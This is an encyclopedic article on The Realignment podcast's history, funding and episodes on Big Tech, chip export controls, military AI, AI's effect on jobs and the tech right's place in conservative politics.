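# The Realignment podcast on AI policy and the tech right

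## The show, its backers and its first debates about technology, 2019–2021

*The Realignment* is an American political podcast that Marshall Kosloff and Saagar Enjeti started in August 2019. Most episodes are roughly hour-long interviews with one guest, often the author of a new book, about how American politics has changed since Donald Trump's election in 2016. Few episodes are about artificial intelligence alone; it usually comes up in conversations about China, factories, the military, electricity or the power of large companies.

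Neither host came from the technology industry. According to Hudson Institute's *Hudson Announces Launch of New Podcast and Media Fellows*, Enjeti was co-hosting *Rising*, a politics programme on Hill TV, at the time of the launch, and Kosloff had been a researcher on the public-television interview programme *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*. Kosloff now conducts most of the interviews. Enjeti, by then co-host of the political show *Breaking Points*, appeared in episode 596 in March 2026, which The Realignment billed as a return. Kosloff interviewed him about Trump's movement and the war with Iran. The directory Play Podcasts lists 602 episodes with a median length of 58 minutes. Output peaked at 151 episodes in 2022 and has since fallen considerably.

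In the first episode, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *The Realignment* (2019), Kosloff traced the "radical shifts" in politics to Trump's election, populist revolts in Europe and a more aggressive China. The guest, J.D. Vance, used the word "realignment" more precisely. He said Republican voters had become more working-class and more distant from the country's biggest companies, while many Republican politicians had grown up in a different party. Conservatives therefore had to work out what they were willing to do for the voters they now had. They hardly had a governing programme to match yet, though Vance credited Senators Marco Rubio and Josh Hawley with thinking about one.

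People who reasoned this way make up much of what commentators call the New Right, the nationalist and populist thinkers and politicians who reject the free-market conservatism that came before Trump. The tech right is a separate group of technology founders, investors and allied writers who joined Trump's coalition or moved towards it. A few people, including Vance, belong to both groups. The groups disagree about a good deal, including industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, tariffs, purchasing or loans.

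In the later AI debates, "compute" means the computing power, mostly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. "Export controls" are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. They matter for AI because compute depends on physical equipment, which a government can stop at a border more easily than an idea.

### Who paid for the show

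The show began at the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank that is hawkish on foreign policy. Hudson made both hosts media fellows and released the episodes as a Hudson podcast. Its launch announcement does not include a dollar figure for the fellowships.

The show moved towards technology when it gained its second backer, Lincoln Network. Graves and Johnson (2023) recall in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* that the group started in 2014 by holding events that brought Washington and Silicon Valley together. In July 2020 Kosloff announced the collaboration in a post for Lincoln Network (2020), and wrote that the show would go to two episodes a week and spend more time on technology policy and on relations between Silicon Valley and Washington. The first two guests on the new schedule were technology investors: Balaji Srinivasan, who discussed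 the quarrel between the industry and the journalists who cover it, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis and defence company Palantir.

Much of the money behind this phase came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California philanthropy. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2021) records a 24-month grant of $330,000 to Lincoln Network, awarded on 24 February 2021, to expand the podcast and pay for a conference and related events. Kosloff was by then Lincoln's director of outreach and media. The group held a conference, a day of talks on the future of the right, which Lincoln Network's *Realignment Live* advertised after the 2022 midterm elections. Lincoln Network renamed itself the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) in April 2023, and Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) records a 12-month grant of $165,000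 for the podcast in June 2024. The two grants total $495,000, at the same yearly rate. FAI also funded a trip to the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of military officials and contractors.

Hewlett itself wanted a new economic consensus, the subject the show was exploring, and two of its executives came on as guests. Jennifer Harris, who directed its Economy and Society Initiative, discussed replacing neoliberalism, roughly the preference for free markets and free trade that had guided both parties since the 1980s, in The Realignment's *Ep. 85*. Hewlett's president, Larry Kramer, covered similar ground in July 2023 in The Realignment's *391* (2023). Hewlett's funding of the show is a reason to be careful with those two interviews in particular, but it is weak evidence that a backer dictated the views in other episodes. Lincoln itself leaned another way, and its co-founder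 Garrett Johnson was arguing in late 2020 against breaking up the large technology companies.

In September 2025 the show moved to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that favours both free markets and a capable state, and its emphasis changed. Niskanen Center's *Marshall Kosloff* lists the host as director of special projects and as an entrepreneur-in-residence at America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund for strategically important technology. Niskanen's spending on the podcast is harder to establish. The Niskanen Center's (2026) annual report for 2025 lists Kosloff among its staff, but its pages on podcasts cover two other shows. The Niskanen Center's (2026) July 2026 donor list has no line for *The Realignment*, but it includes two Hewlett grants for general operations, $265,000 starting in September 2025 and $1.5 million starting in January 2026. The first grant starts in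 the month the show moved, which hints at a connection but doesn't establish one.

Some of the show's notes from 2024 link to the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm whose founders later became prominent in the tech right. In the notes to The Realignment's *474* (2024), an interview dated 2 May with the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger about great-power rivalry, the link sits between an appeal for paying subscribers and the address of the show's newsletter, with no sponsorship label. It could have been a paid placement, an exchange of promotion between two podcasts or a plain recommendation. The show has also used this space for other things. In July 2025, the notes to The Realignment's *560* (2025) began with a job posting at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and included a referral link. Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, has been a guest once,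 according to Podchaser's *The Realignment*. None of this is evidence that the firm paid for the link, so the record doesn't support calling it advertising.

### J.D. Vance in the first episode

The hosts recorded their first interview, with J.D. Vance, at a Washington conference on national conservatism and released it on 6 August 2019. Vance, who became vice-president in 2025, was then known for his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*. He had worked for the investor Peter Thiel at Mithril Capital and was managing partner of Rise of the Rest, a fund for companies away from the coasts.

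Vance said Americans should regard China as they ought to have regarded Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s, except that China was larger, more ambitious and so more dangerous. He thought letting it into the World Trade Organization had probably been a mistake. He said the Chinese government used industrial policy to pull whole supply chains out of the United States, citing the iPhone, whose many components gave China both jobs and an advantage in new technologies. He also accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property.

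In the Hudson Institute transcript, Vance turns the complaint about theft into a theory of why American technology had disappointed. A company developing a drug spends heavily up front and needs a patent to earn the money back. If a Chinese competitor can copy the drug, investors will hesitate. Facebook and Google are less exposed because their value rests on network effects. People join Facebook because their friends are already there, and a competitor who copies the code does not get those users. Investors therefore favour software over medicine, energy and transport. Productivity then grows more slowly, and fewer good jobs appear for people without advanced degrees.

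Vance offered no figures for this argument. Software is also cheap to copy and sell to millions of people, so it would attract investors whatever China did. Besides theft, Vance blamed the lack of a national research strategy, legal incentives that favoured software and a general loss of faith in the future. He credited Thiel with much of this way of thinking.

Vance wanted much more technology, including cheaper energy and a faster route to Mars, although the hosts introduced him as a venture capitalist with a "skepticism of technology". His skepticism was directed at the companies that had absorbed the talent. He said that neuroscientists at large technology firms earned more for making apps attractive, or addictive, than others earned for trying to cure Alzheimer's disease, and that the Alzheimer's work was worth more. He thought the government should create incentives for such work through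 basic research. He did not want officials choosing investments for companies, and joked about a President Kamala Harris running a venture fund from the Oval Office.

Delegates at the conference had just voted for a resolution in favour of industrial policy, and Vance had spoken for it alongside its main advocate, the policy writer Oren Cass. Asked how he would answer defenders of the market, Vance granted that prices are a very good way to direct resources, but said the United States already had an industrial policy and would not admit it. He cited Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. He argued that because this gave Google and Facebook a protection other businesses lacked, Washington was already favouring one industry, and the question was whether it would do so deliberately.

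This is a better argument against complacency than for any particular subsidy. A free-market conservative could accept every fact in it and conclude only that the advantages existing law gives software firms should be repealed.

Vance also thought the platforms were biased against conservatives, and that shifting even 2% of the electorate could change political history. He said they had done moral harm, citing reports about child sexual abuse material on YouTube, and that conservatives should be comfortable using political power against such harm. Kosloff linked the collapse of local newspapers to the advertising algorithms of Facebook and Google. Vance said that changing the platforms' legal status might help a little, but that he did not know how to solve the problem.

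AI did not come up. Enjeti came closest with his last question, which was whether "tides of technology and algorithms" would overwhelm people's lives whatever governments did. Vance called talk of inevitability a cop-out. He said Americans had chosen cheaper Chinese goods over millions of jobs in the 1990s and could choose differently now. Later arguments about whether anyone can slow or steer AI repeat this disagreement.

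In the interview, Vance wanted the government to restrain the big technology companies and also to beat China in technology. Nobody remarked that these aims could conflict. They were easy to combine in 2019, because he thought the companies were putting their best people to work on trivial products, but this is much harder once those companies are building AI systems that the American and Chinese governments both regard as strategic.

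### Big Tech and the case against industrial policy

Over the next year, Enjeti and Kosloff discussed "Big Tech", the handful of very large internet and device companies, with conservatives who disagreed about it. They had begun in episode 3 of *The Realignment* with two guests from outside that dispute. Matt Stoller, a critic of monopoly at the Open Markets Institute, and Zach Graves, Lincoln Network's head of policy, discussed where the populist backlash against Silicon Valley came from.

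Rachel Bovard, a senior adviser to the Internet Accountability Project, made the conservative case for regulation in episode 9. As Enjeti and Kosloff summarised it in *The Realignment*, she claimed that technology companies can threaten privacy and free speech as much as government can. This broke with American conservatives' long-standing view of the state as the main danger to liberty and private firms as part of the protection against it. Anyone who accepts Bovard's premise has a reason to regulate a company for its power, whatever it sells, and that reasoning applies to AI developers with little change.

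Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator whom Vance had praised, was the guest in episode 13, on 29 October 2019. He had already introduced a bill that would require the largest platforms to show political neutrality to keep their Section 230 protection. The interview covered political, economic and technological change. By the time the hosts, Enjeti and Kosloff, reran it in 2020, they saw China and Silicon Valley as parts of one subject. In *The Realignment Ep. 36*, they said they were rerunning it because of events in Hong Kong, the state of the economy and disputes about speech on the platforms.

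Early in 2020, Klon Kitchen of the Heritage Foundation came on the show for what Enjeti and Kosloff, in *The Realignment Ep. 22*, billed as a debate over the right's response to Big Tech. Heritage had been a leading free-market think tank for decades, so its need for such a debate suggests how far opinion on the right had moved. Garrett Johnson made the case for restraint in an article for *The American Conservative*, which Lincoln Network's *Policy Update for November-December 2020* (2020) quotes. He thought that breaking up the leading firms would punish success and lead to years of litigation, and he preferred rules that would help smaller competitors. After the show partnered with Lincoln, it kept inviting people who opposed such restraint. Bovard returned in September 2020, in The Realignment's *Ep. 57* (2020), to discuss the Supreme Court and the proposed deal over the Chinese-owned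 app TikTok.

The hosts were less neutral on industrial policy. Enjeti had told Vance that accepting any role for government in the economy was the real breakthrough of 2016, and in *The Realignment Ep. 25* the hosts gave Cass a platform to launch American Compass, an organisation for a new conservative economics. Kosloff did raise the standard objections. He brought up Solyndra, the solar manufacturer that went bankrupt after receiving a federal loan guarantee, and asked Vance what had happened to the individual.

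The fullest reply came from Thomas Duesterberg, a senior fellow at Hudson, who argued that industrial policy was not the best response to Chinese competition or to fragile supply chains (Duesterberg, Kosloff and Enjeti, *The Realignment Ep. 40*). He disagreed with Vance and Cass about the remedy, but all three took Chinese competition seriously.

The extent of the disagreement depends on what industrial policy includes. Vance's 2019 version was mild, with more money for basic research, better incentives and no officials picking companies. Many free-market economists could accept most of that. But if the aim is to have a particular kind of factory on American soil, someone in government has to decide which firms get the money. Semiconductors were the obvious case, and by December 2020 Lincoln's Dan Lips had published a paper on the chip industry and China's state-managed technology sector.

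## Chips, military AI and jobs, 2022–2024

The show came to AI partly through semiconductors. On 4 October 2022 it released episode 295, an interview with Tufts University professor Chris Miller about his book *Chip War*. According to The Realignment's *The Chip War and the Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology*, the conversation covered how microchips became the world's most critical resource, why Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing, what an invasion of the island would mean and whether the United States could bring production home. The episode description doesn't mention AI.

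The Realignment devoted all of episode 355, *The Global AI Race and the Future of Great Power Competition*, to AI on 21 March 2023, almost four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guest was Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The episode's description covers the national security side of AI and the plans of the United States, Europe and China to dominate the field. Scharre made his argument at more length in a book and on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*.

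### Why so few chipmakers matter so much

Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that Taiwan made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips and that factories there depend on machines very few companies can build. These include lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use it. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together control 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported more than $400 billion of chips a year and made none of the most advanced ones.

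No American factory made the most advanced chips either, but the foreign factories relied on American technology, which gave the US government a say in where their chips went. It first used that power against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In October 2022, days after Miller's episode came out, the Biden administration applied it to China as a whole. The new export controls covered the best graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train large AI models, and the tools and software for making advanced chips.

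Scharre thought the limits on chipmaking tools were almost more important than those on chips. A country that can't buy chips may learn to make them, but it will struggle without the machines. The limits would work only if Japan and the Netherlands joined, and both had by then said they would.

The same concentration endangers the United States. The Chinese Communist Party has pledged to absorb Taiwan, by force if necessary, and a war there could cut off the supply of chips to American companies and everyone else.

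### Scharre's four elements

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) argues that data, computing power, talent and institutions will decide the contest over AI. He leaves out algorithms because they are hard to control. New methods soon spread, so a lasting advantage has to come from something a rival can't easily copy.

Scharre disputed the common assumption that data favours China because it has more internet users and a government with few limits on surveillance. He argued that the number of users a company has matters more, and American companies have users all over the world. Facebook and YouTube had more than 2 billion each, compared with 1.2 billion for China's WeChat. The Chinese government also regulates what private companies may do with personal data, in part because it doesn't want anyone else to have its spying powers. And data collected for one purpose may be useless for another.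 For example, pictures of Chinese faces don't help a system recognise other faces or fly a fighter aircraft.

Scharre saw a commanding American lead in both compute and talent. More than half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90% of those who took a doctorate there stayed. Scharre said that cutting off this flow would be one of the biggest mistakes the United States could make, and he wanted better screening against espionage instead. A China hawk who accepts this argument can't easily favour keeping Chinese scientists out.

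Scharre used "institutions" to mean the organisations that put a technology to use. He gave the example of the aeroplane, which Americans invented but which gave their country no meaningful advantage by the Second World War, when every great power had aircraft. The American and Japanese navies worked out how to fight from aircraft carriers, while Britain had the same machines but fell behind because of quarrels within its armed forces. Scharre's publisher calls institutions perhaps the most critical of the four, but they are also the hardest to measure. GPUs can be counted, but people can attribute almost any outcome to good or bad institutions after the fact.

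### The compute gap in late 2026

The count still heavily favours the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei would have less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased its production of AI chips a hundredfold by 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts calculate a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Both figures are based on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment, and cover only this site.

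Memory is the main bottleneck for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Huawei can't easily catch up on that second measure because it is stuck with older manufacturing processes, roughly the effect Scharre expected the limits on tools to have.

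Scharre's larger prediction has held up less well. He said that without the hardware China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability," but Chinese companies now release the best openly available models, which are some months behind the strongest public American ones. He also said in 2023 that China was often only a few months behind, so the gap in models has stayed fairly steady while the gap in chips has been large.

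The controls have also changed a good deal since 2022, and have sometimes been loosened. In 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling China its H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and then reversed the ban. Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). By the end of the year Trump had decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds and that they settled on 25%. The Commerce Department later approved nearly 580,000 of the chips.

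Few of the US-approved Nvidia chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites earlier Reuters reporting that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

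The case against the sales rests mostly on how much computing power they would give China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Huang made a commercial case for the sales, telling lawmakers that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. That explains why Nvidia would want the sales, but it doesn't answer the security argument. Beijing's restrictions complicate both positions, since China has turned away many of the chips that Washington was prepared to sell.

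However, Chinese companies can still use chips they don't own by renting time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres already supplying it have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, are exempt.

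The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced.

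The leverage that made chips a promising policy tool in 2022 is real, but using it is harder than inspecting goods at a border. Officials now have to know who is using a machine in Malaysia as well as where it is.

### AI for supply chains and the military

Several guests in 2023 were building or financing AI products. Megan Reiss, the founder of SolidIntel and a former national security adviser to Senator Mitt Romney, appeared in episode 389 to discuss geopolitical risk. According to The Realignment's *The New Era of Geopolitical Risk*, the interview covered how AI could untangle complicated supply chains and help people cope with disruptions from the pandemic, the trade war with China and the war in Ukraine.

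Gilman Louie, the guest in episode 423 on 2 November, runs America's Frontier Fund, which invests in AI, energy and advanced manufacturing. Kosloff is now an entrepreneur-in-residence there. The Realignment's *How America Can Win the Frontier Technology Renaissance* is mainly about how to out-compete China, though it also mentions the promise and peril of new technologies. The next day's guests, David Adler and William Bonvillian, discussed the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises domestic chip factories, and the loss of American leadership in manufacturing.

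The FAI-funded trip to the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023 led to a series on defence tech, the newer and often venture-funded companies that sell software, drones and AI to the military. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Realignment* lists five interviews, released between 7 and 19 December 2023.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, appeared first, in episode 436. He blamed the defence industry's troubles on the "Last Supper", a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon officials told contractors that budgets would shrink and that many of them would not survive. According to the episode description, the mergers that followed left the industry with too few companies and too much focus on finance, and the country had not mobilised it as it did before the Second World War. Sankar called for more "founders" like those who built the arsenals of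 that war and the Cold War. He later wrote a book with Madeline Hart and spoke at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference.

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and runs the venture firm 8VC, returned to the show the following day in episode 437. He and Kosloff discussed how technology can deter war and how inventors can avoid becoming cogs in the older defence industry. In episode 438, Mike Slagh, who runs a company called Shift and founded a summit for defence investors, argued for an American "civil-military fusion." The phrase usually refers to China's policy of putting civilian technology at the army's disposal, so Slagh was proposing to compete with China partly by adopting a similar policy.

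In episode 439, on 14 December, John Brennan discussed AI's effect on warfare and how the United States could keep its advantage. Brennan, who is not the former CIA director of the same name, ran the government business of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems. Matthew George, whose company Merlin Labs develops autonomous flight, closed the series in episode 441 with the case for the technology, including its possible use in a war in the Indo-Pacific.

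All five guests had products, investments or a business network in the field, and nobody in the series argued against them. The interviews were also short. The longest lasted 40 minutes and Lonsdale's less than 24, while the show's median is 58. Episodes 420 to 450, from October 2023 to January 2024, include another such investor, Heather Jo Richman of the U.S. Defense Investors Network, who discussed military technologies, including AI, that the United States could develop with Britain and Australia. Kosloff also moderated an FAI discussion in December with Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in Trump's first administration who was by then another Scale AI executive. Brennan's is the only one of those 31 numbered episodes with AI in its title, so during these months the show treated AI mainly as a matter for people who sell it to governments.

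Sankar's account of consolidation is plausible, because a buyer with few suppliers usually pays more and waits longer. But the conclusion that the Pentagon should buy from new companies favours Palantir, though a financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. A few successful newcomers could also come to dominate their markets, as the older contractors did.

The case for deterrence is weaker. It assumes that better American technology will persuade China that it would lose a war. Scharre, who had no such product to sell, told the Council on Foreign Relations that military AI was a level playing field because commercial companies develop it and both countries have them. He contrasted it with stealth aircraft, which secret American laboratories developed years before anyone else. If he is right, buying AI faster might only keep the United States level with China. Scharre also expected AI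 to speed up military decisions. Faster decisions help the side that is ahead, but they leave both sides less time to find out that a warning was false.

### Jobs

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, discussed AI's effect on jobs in episode 370 in 2023. The Realignment's *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Cause Mass Unemployment* links to the essay the interview was based on and to the 2011 Marc Andreessen essay it argues against. Andreessen wrote that software was "eating the world" and would upend industries such as health care and education.

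*Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (Lee 2023) began by checking that prediction against the most successful internet companies founded since about 2009. Many were social networks and messaging services, a business that technology companies already dominated. Payment companies had improved finance without overturning it. The best test was the "sharing economy", where software companies sold taxi rides, lodging and office space, and their record was poor. WeWork failed to remake commercial property, and the scooter company Bird lost 97% of its market value. Uber and Airbnb survived, but Uber was only a modest improvement on taxis and Airbnb had only a modest share of lodging. People still went to much the same schools and hospitals as they had ten or twenty years before.

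Lee expected AI to meet the same limits, because most of the American economy consists of physical goods and services such as homes, meals and haircuts. An AI that knew everything about plumbing would still need a body that could climb a ladder and handle a pipe. In a 2015 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, humanoid robots often fell over when they tried to open doors and turn valves. In 2023 a leading humanoid robot had only just been fitted with hands, and they crushed whatever it picked up.

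Lee thought people would pay for human company even if robots were good. Starbucks could already automate most of its coffee-making, but its customers were buying the experience of having a person make the drink. Parents would not leave a small child with a machine, however safe it was.

Where AI did take over part of a job, lowering the cost of the work could increase demand for it. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers in the United States changed little between 1980 and 2010. Lee expected employers to use better coding tools mostly to produce more software. Workers who did lose their jobs could move to other occupations, and the government could keep total employment up by cutting interest rates, cutting taxes or spending more.

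Lee thought AI might affect the economy more than the internet had and would push some office workers into new careers. In the essay, he argued only that it would not cause mass unemployment, so a decline in white-collar work alone would not prove him wrong.

Such a decline may have begun in the month Lee published. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs. The study identifies AI only as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the pre-pandemic trend being the right baseline, and higher interest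 rates or a correction after the hiring of 2021 and 2022 could explain part of the shortfall.

Payroll records give stronger evidence that AI is involved. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from the payroll company ADP up to September 2025. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to others, after controlling for shocks to particular firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it, and the result held when technology companies were excluded. Interest rates alone don't easily explain the pattern, though it remains a correlation.

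In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people actually used Anthropic's AI models for them. They detected no effect on employment, but real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023. The two studies differ but may be compatible, because a total for a whole occupation can hide a fall among its youngest members if their older colleagues keep their jobs. The effect on wages was largest among the lowest earners, and there was none among the highest. Lee had thought AI might narrow the gap between graduates and everyone else, because the better-paid occupations looked more exposed.

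Lee's evidence about robots comes from 2015 and early 2023. It is the part of the essay most likely to become outdated, because a humanoid robot with better hands would weaken it. He also argued that manufacturers would need many years to build enough robots to affect employment, an argument that doesn't depend on how well any one robot works.

So far the figures fit Lee's central claim, since total employment has grown while white-collar employment has shrunk. They fit the comparison to bank tellers less well, because there cheaper work creates enough demand to keep people in the same occupation. His argument depends more on displaced workers finding other jobs, and on spending or lower interest rates creating those jobs. That works only while there are enough jobs that AI and robots can't do more cheaply, or that customers want a person to do.

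## The tech right and its opponents within the right, 2023–2026

On 21 December 2023 *The Realignment* released the FAI discussion between Michael Kratsios and Jennifer Pahlka about bringing people from the technology industry into government. Kratsios had been chief of staff at Thiel Capital, one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, before becoming the government's chief technology officer under Donald Trump. Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, had been deputy chief technology officer under Barack Obama. According to *The Realignment*, they discussed what technology could contribute to the national interest, the idea of a "tour of duty" in government, and Washington's sclerotic politics.

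On this account, the industry and the government had a recruitment problem that people from either party could work on. By the time Kratsios returned to government in 2025 as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the industry's relations with Washington had become much more partisan.

The Realignment was slow to take this up. In March 2024 the retired admiral James Stavridis and his co-author Elliot Ackerman discussed AI and biotechnology while talking about their novel *2054*. In April the show ran two episodes on the bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok. Adam Klein wanted the law to restrict foreign ownership of social media apps, as it does for radio stations, while Corbin Barthold thought the bill violated the First Amendment. None of these episodes was about the politics of the people who build the technology.

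### Why Silicon Valley moved right

Kosloff discussed that subject at Reboot 2024, an FAI conference, on a panel with the *New York Times* reporter Teddy Schleifer and Samo Burja, founder of the research firm Bismarck Analysis. According to The Realignment's *Reboot 2024* (2024), they talked about how far Silicon Valley had moved to the right in the Trump era and whether the Democrats could win back the industry's centre after Biden. The second question makes sense only if much of the industry was still undecided.

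They also discussed the "techlash", the backlash against large technology companies that began in the late 2010s. It can't be the whole explanation, because conservatives took part in it, including Josh Hawley and Rachel Bovard, who had both made the case against the companies on the podcast. The techlash explains more if founders cared most about who was in office, since a hostile regulator hurts a company more than a hostile senator does. Under Biden, the Federal Trade Commission filed a monopoly suit against Amazon in 2023.

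Many conservatives had their own grievance from those years, which Dean Ball described in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) on his last day at the White House science office, where he had led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan. He said that many of the companies building AI had congratulated themselves on undermining Trump in his first term, and cited Google's refusal to work with the Defense Department. Alan Rozenshtein asked whether the objection had been to military work rather than to Trump, and Ball answered that there was no chance Google would have refused Obama. He couldn't prove that, but he also mentioned employees' protests against contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, which fit his reading better because immigration enforcement was one of the main issues dividing the parties.

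Ball had been a conservative for about 15 years and didn't count himself as part of the new tech right. He said he didn't really know what the tech right was, and that people who had been in the coalition longer viewed the newcomers with some suspicion.

### Jon Askonas and the technology agenda for the family

Episode 534, from 4 February 2025, is the show's main treatment of the tech right. The guest, Jon Askonas, teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and was a fellow at FAI, which supported the show. He and Kosloff talked for more than an hour about Silicon Valley's turn to the right and its effect on the conservative movement.

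The episode description divides Trump's coalition into four groups: MAGA, MAHA, the tech right and conservatives. MAGA here means Trump's populist base, and MAHA is Make America Healthy Again, the movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that campaigns on food and chronic disease. The conservatives who matter most to Askonas's argument are social conservatives, whose politics start from religion and the family.

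These groups could easily agree on some things. The episode covered the conflict between USAID, the foreign aid agency, and DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. A populist who dislikes foreign aid and a founder who dislikes bureaucracy can both support cutting an aid agency. They agree less about how technology affects people, and the episode's title also mentions smartphones and pornography.

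The Realignment linked to two pieces that Askonas had co-written. The first, *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025), was a statement by five authors published six days earlier in the religious journal *First Things*. It welcomes innovation but argues that the market has failed to produce technology that supports the family. Its 28 signatories included Oren Cass, Utah's governor Spencer Cox, the Heritage Foundation's president Kevin Roberts, and Christopher DeMuth, who chairs the National Conservatism Conference.

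Several of the statement's ten principles would suit the tech right. Toscano and colleagues want a renewed programme of crewed spaceflight, more open-source software and fewer restrictions on producing things at home. They also want people to own their data and have a right to repair what they buy.

Other principles conflict with projects popular in Silicon Valley. They favour treating chronic disease over pursuing radical life extension, and helping women conceive naturally over bypassing the female body. They would also hold companies liable for designing platforms that exploit children. AI is named only once, in a call for protection from pornography, sex robots and "AI sexual companions". The eighth principle is more relevant to AI. It favours machines that make workers more skilled over machines that replace them, and would "balance the pace of automation" with spending on retraining.

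Askonas and Toscano (2025) give the reasoning behind that principle in *Technology for the American Family*. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Norway and China all have trouble with marriage and fertility, despite very different cultures and economies. They look for what the countries share and settle on technology. Before the late 18th century most families made things at home. Industry moved that work to factories and offices, and the household became mainly a place of consumption. Later inventions such as cars and home appliances made husbands and wives less dependent on their children and neighbours.

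The comparison is suggestive, but the four countries share more than technology. All have become richer and more urban, and women in all four spend longer in education. Technology caused some of these changes too, so it is hard to say how slowing a particular technology would affect marriage.

Askonas and Toscano make a more concrete argument about jobs. They cite research by Grant Martsolf and Brad Wilcox, which found that working-class men were more likely to form families if they had stable jobs paying at least $60,000 a year with health benefits. Truck driving, the most common job for men with only a high school education, does well by this measure compared with jobs in health care, shops or restaurants. Askonas and Toscano say that replacing the drivers within a few years would destroy millions of families.

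Askonas and Toscano take their remedy from David Ricardo, an economist whom defenders of free trade often quote. Ricardo accepted that a country might impose a tax or tariff on a disruptive new industry and reduce the rate over time, which would slow the change without stopping it. Askonas and Toscano would also help displaced workers, through programmes modelled on existing ones for people who lose their jobs to trade, and invest in the places where those workers live.

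This challenges Timothy B. Lee's expectation that displaced workers would find other jobs. Askonas and Toscano could agree with him and still object, because a former truck driver who becomes a shop assistant is employed but, by their figures, less likely to marry. They admit that the research doesn't settle the direction of causation. Men who are already more likely to marry may also be better at getting and keeping steady jobs.

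The help for workers is the weaker part of the plan. Programmes for people displaced by trade already existed while American factories were closing, and the New Right owes much of its support to the feeling that they weren't enough. The plan would strengthen these programmes, but it doesn't explain why they would work better for people displaced by automation. A declining tax would have a more definite effect, though it would also delay any benefits of the new machines.

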